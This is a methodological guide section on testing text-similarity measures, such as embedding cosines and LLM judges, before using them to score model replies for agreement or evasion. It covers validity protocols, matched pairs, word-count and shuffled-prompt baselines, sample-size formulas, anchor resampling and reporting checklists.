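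## How can a similarity measure be tested before it is used?

Cosines, NLI models and LLM judges all produce an output whether or not it reflects the behavior a developer cares about. The developer can check this by trying the measure on labeled text, and choosing that text takes most of the effort. A careless choice can make a useless score look good or an informative one look inverted, as in the comparison of reversals with full restatements.

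### The Construct Validity Protocol

In their work on the Proxy Presumption, Li and colleagues propose a Construct Validity Protocol for measures based on embeddings. It has three phases:

1. Define the construct, list the nuisances that could move the score, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. Run the measure on these texts and have experts judge which cues seem to drive the scores.
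2. Design the measure to reduce the effect of the nuisances, for example by rewriting the texts or removing a direction from the embeddings.
3. Test the measure and report the evidence on "Validity Cards", of which there are five kinds.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Do the scores stay the same after small changes, such as a switch to a similar encoder? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores match an independent measure, such as expert ratings? |
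| Discriminant and incremental validity | How well do the nuisances alone predict the score? Does the score improve on them in predicting human labels? |
| Known-groups validity | Does the score separate the texts that experts chose as high and low? |
| Predictive validity | Does the score predict the outcomes it should, and not those it shouldn't? |

Li and colleagues consider discriminant and incremental validity the main test, but researchers rarely run it. Of 17 influential papers that measured social concepts in text, 11 reported solid evidence of reliability. None fully showed that its score was distinct from nuisance factors such as topic, style and length, though 11 gave partial evidence.

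Their gratitude example shows why incremental validity needs a separate check. Nuisance features, mainly vocabulary, identified grateful comments with an AUROC of 0.966, about the same as the best version of the embedding score. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.983, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.4% to 1.7%. The embedding score therefore added information that the nuisance features lacked, even though on its own it was no better than they were.

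Li and colleagues have not run the whole protocol on a new dataset, so nobody knows how much work it takes or how often a measure would pass. The protocol is also general, and testing a score for a model's behavior needs more specific steps.

### Define the behavior and label examples

Suppose a developer wants to measure agreement, defined as supporting the claim in the user's message. The developer has to decide how the definition applies to difficult cases, such as a reply that accepts the claim but rejects the user's reasons for it. The main nuisances, which can change the similarity score even when agreement stays the same, are shared words, topic, length and format. Listing them before looking at any scores makes it harder to adjust the definition later to fit the results.

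At least two people should then label the same replies without seeing the scores. Errors in their labels limit how well any measure can appear to do. If a fraction e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With one label in ten wrong, a perfect score would measure only 0.90, and a true AUROC of 0.70 would measure 0.66.

If the labelers often differ, the definition may be unclear. Matching labels don't prove that the definition is right, because two people could consistently mistake politeness for agreement. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) points out that researchers who label text with language models typically stop once the labels match those of human coders, without testing whether the labels capture the intended concept.

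### Build matched pairs

Testing a measure on a sample of real replies shows how often its scores are wrong in ordinary use. To find out why they are wrong, a developer also needs matched pairs, drawn from four replies to each prompt as in Frias's two-by-two test. Frias advises developers to add two kinds of pair to their software tests: texts that share wording but differ in decision, and texts that share a decision but no wording.

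The word overlap has to match closely between agreeing and disagreeing replies. Frias split the pairs at each of his two overlap levels into a higher and a lower half, whose Jaccard overlaps differed by about 0.08 to 0.16. Cosine similarity still distinguished the halves, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.93. An imbalance of that size between agreeing and disagreeing replies could easily be mistaken for sensitivity to stance. Frias used a significance test to check for imbalance, but with 10 pairs in a group such a test can miss a real difference, so it also matters how close the average overlaps are.

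A test can control for wording and still be too easy. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) checked an encoder on 78 cases, each comparing possible endings to a speaker's sentence. In one, the encoder had to place "was a really tough experience" closer to "was incredibly challenging and difficult" than to "from the main hallway suddenly". This is a sensible check for a study of how much possible endings vary, but an encoder that captured only topic could pass it. A test of whether two texts agree would also need an ending with the opposite meaning, such as "was a really easy experience".

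A developer can also use matched pairs to test whether a single cut-off works, by finding the best cut-off separately for high and low overlap and comparing the two. In Frias's tests, the two cut-offs always differed by more than 0.087, the largest difference in average cosine between same and opposite decisions. Nobody could have chosen a good cut-off in advance without knowing how much each text would overlap with its original.

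### Compare with word counts and shuffled prompts

Scoring the same pairs by Jaccard overlap or weighted word counts takes almost no work. If these word-based scores do as well as the encoder, there is no reason to use the encoder alone, though the gratitude example suggests trying them together. On matched pairs, Jaccard overlap should have an AUROC near 0.5 at each overlap level; otherwise, the matching has failed.

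Another baseline keeps each reply and its label but replaces the prompt with another from the test set. Suppose the cosine has an AUROC of 0.70 for agreement with the real prompts and 0.68 with shuffled ones. Most of its success must then come from the replies alone, perhaps because disagreeing replies are longer. If the score depended on how each reply relates to its prompt, shuffling would lower the AUROC to about 0.5.

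A fall to 0.5 is necessary but not sufficient, because shuffling also removes any shared topic and wording. *The More Similar, the Better* (2023) compared the similarity of consecutive turns in couples' conversations with that in 1,000 random reorderings. The real order scored higher than every reordering for all couples in pleasant conversations and for 41 of 49 couples in arguments. The other eight couples had fewer pairs of turns to compare, an average of 30 against 77. Neighboring turns therefore have something in common, but it could be just the topic.

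A stricter baseline replaces the prompt with a similar one. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) tests whether two models write similar stories for the same prompt. As a baseline, it compares one model's story with the other model's stories for the three most similar prompts. It selects these prompts once with an encoder and once with weighted word counts. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) pairs speakers who did the same task but never talked to each other, to separate adaptation to a partner from vocabulary that comes from the task.

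For a measure of agreement, the strictest replacement prompt makes the opposite claim, such as "The city should keep Main Street open to cars." Replies that agreed with closing the street now disagree with the prompt, so if their scores barely change, the measure isn't tracking stance.

### How many pairs are enough?

The standard error of 0.13 for Frias's groups of 10 comes from a general formula, which Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, give in the form of a variance. For a useless score with n₁ positive and n₂ negative cases, the standard error is

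√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

About 95% of useless scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

| Positive and negative cases | Standard error | 95% range for a useless score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 10 and 190 | 0.09 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

An AUROC of 0.70 could easily be chance with 10 cases of each kind, but not with 100. The last row has the same total as the row with 100 of each, but its range is more than twice as wide because the smaller class limits the precision. If evasion is rare, labeling more direct replies will hardly help, so a developer needs to find more evasive ones.

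Dowding and Haufe also give a formula for scores that do carry information. By that formula, a test with 10 cases of each kind would detect a true AUROC of 0.70 only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 32 cases of each kind.

Showing that an encoder beats a word-count baseline usually takes more. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference between two AUROCs measured on the same cases:

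var(A₁) + var(A₂) − 2 × cov(A₁, A₂)

With 100 cases of each kind, two AUROCs near 0.70 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, the standard error of their difference is about 0.04, so an advantage of less than about 0.07 could be due to chance.

The more encoders a developer tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will score well by chance. With nine useless and independent encoders, there is a 20% chance that at least one scores above the upper end of the range in the table. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that corrects for such multiple comparisons. When Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine language models on a benchmark with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant after the correction. A simpler precaution is to choose the encoder on one set of texts and test it on another.

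### Resample by anchor

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but matched pairs share an anchor, the prompt or original text from which the tester built them. An unusual anchor affects all its pairs at once. For an average score, *GYROval* (2026) gives the resulting increase in variance, called the design effect, as

1 + ρ × (n − 1)

where n is the average number of items per anchor and ρ is the correlation between items with the same anchor. If 40 replies come from 10 prompts and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the average is only as precise as one from 16 independent replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups made the standard errors on three benchmarks between 1.1 and 3 times as large. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

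The effect on an AUROC can go either way. If every prompt has both an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, an unusual prompt may raise both scores and leave their order unchanged. Resampling whole anchors allows for both possibilities:

1. Draw anchors at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Include all the pairs that belong to each drawn anchor, counting them twice if the anchor came up twice.
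3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared resampling pairs with resampling groups, using 1,200 pairs of research proposals from 200 groups. Its intervals were 11–27% wider when it resampled groups.

Ignoring the shared originals would have lowered the p-value of Frias's perfect inversions from 0.002 to about 0.00001. Both are small, but in a less extreme case, ignoring them could change whether a result counts as significant.

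Resampling can't make up for having too few anchors. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for a related method, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are fewer. Writing 50 prompts with four replies each is therefore better than 10 prompts with 20 each.

### Use other people's texts and judgments

A measure should also work on texts its developers didn't write. The regression on cosine and overlap failed this test. The developers should finalize the encoder, the cut-off and any correction before looking at the new texts. Real user messages are probably the best source, since two batches from one language model may share habits even if it wrote them in separate sessions.

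Human judgments can also come from the people who will use the results. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, had six experts arrange statements about Danish policy, 20 at a time, with similar ones close together. Six doctoral students did the same on a screen with descriptions of how US agencies use AI. For each statement, the researchers took every pair of other statements and noted which one the person had placed closer. An encoder makes the same choice by cosine, so they could compare its choices with each person's:

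agreement = 2 × (share of matching choices) − 1

Chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. They averaged this over a range of rules for discarding near-ties.

On statements about responsible AI, the experts agreed with each other at about 0.65, and the best of 32 encoders scored 0.27 lower. The gap was 0.18 for statements about welfare and 0.16 for the US descriptions. The formula doubles the share of matching choices, so a gap of 0.27 means about 13 or 14 fewer matches per 100 choices.

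The errors came from a lack of background knowledge. The experts placed a complaint about central regulation near a statement that revising the Budget Law takes too long, because that law is a form of central regulation. The best encoder placed the complaint closer to a statement about inequality and polarization.

A standard benchmark would have been an unreliable guide to choosing an encoder. Its ranking correlated at 0.62 with the ranking from the experts' judgments, and the encoder that best matched the experts was only 14th on the benchmark. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this: developers mostly optimize embeddings for prediction and retrieval, which may not make them good scientific instruments.

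The study also tested two word-based baselines. Word overlap ranked last of the 34 methods on every dataset. On the responsible AI statements, a weighted count of short character sequences ranked 23rd at matching the experts but third at sorting the statements into clusters. Because a baseline's performance can vary this much between tasks on the same texts, a developer should run it on the task the measure will be used for.

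Rystrøm and colleagues had only 12 participants, and five of the six Danish experts worked at one think tank, so the experts may have agreed partly because they share an outlook. Participants also saw 20 statements together, while an encoder embeds each one separately. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a fixed map built from the participants' arrangements beat the best encoders by 0.13 to 0.30. But the researchers scored the map on the same judgments they used to build it, which gave it an advantage.

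The participants judged similarity, which is different from agreement or evasion. To validate a score for agreement, a developer could show people two replies and ask which agrees more with the user.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the measurement and to tell whether wording could explain it.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Encoder and version | Encoders differ widely in their typical cosines and in how they respond to reversals |
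| Prefix, the instruction placed before the text | In the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, changing it raised agreement with people by up to 0.08 |
| Pooling and embedding length | Both change the vector, even with the same encoder |
| Text length, and any text cut off | Length affects the cosine, and an encoder can't respond to words it never receives |
| Labels and agreement between labelers | Errors in the labels limit the AUROC |
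| Average word overlap in each class | A difference between classes could explain the result |
| Results for word counts and shuffled prompts | They show whether the encoder adds anything and whether the pairing matters |
| Number of pairs and anchors | Both affect the confidence interval |
| Error rate for each type of change | An average can hide a complete failure on one type |

The last item matters most when some changes are rare but dangerous, such as a changed drug dose.
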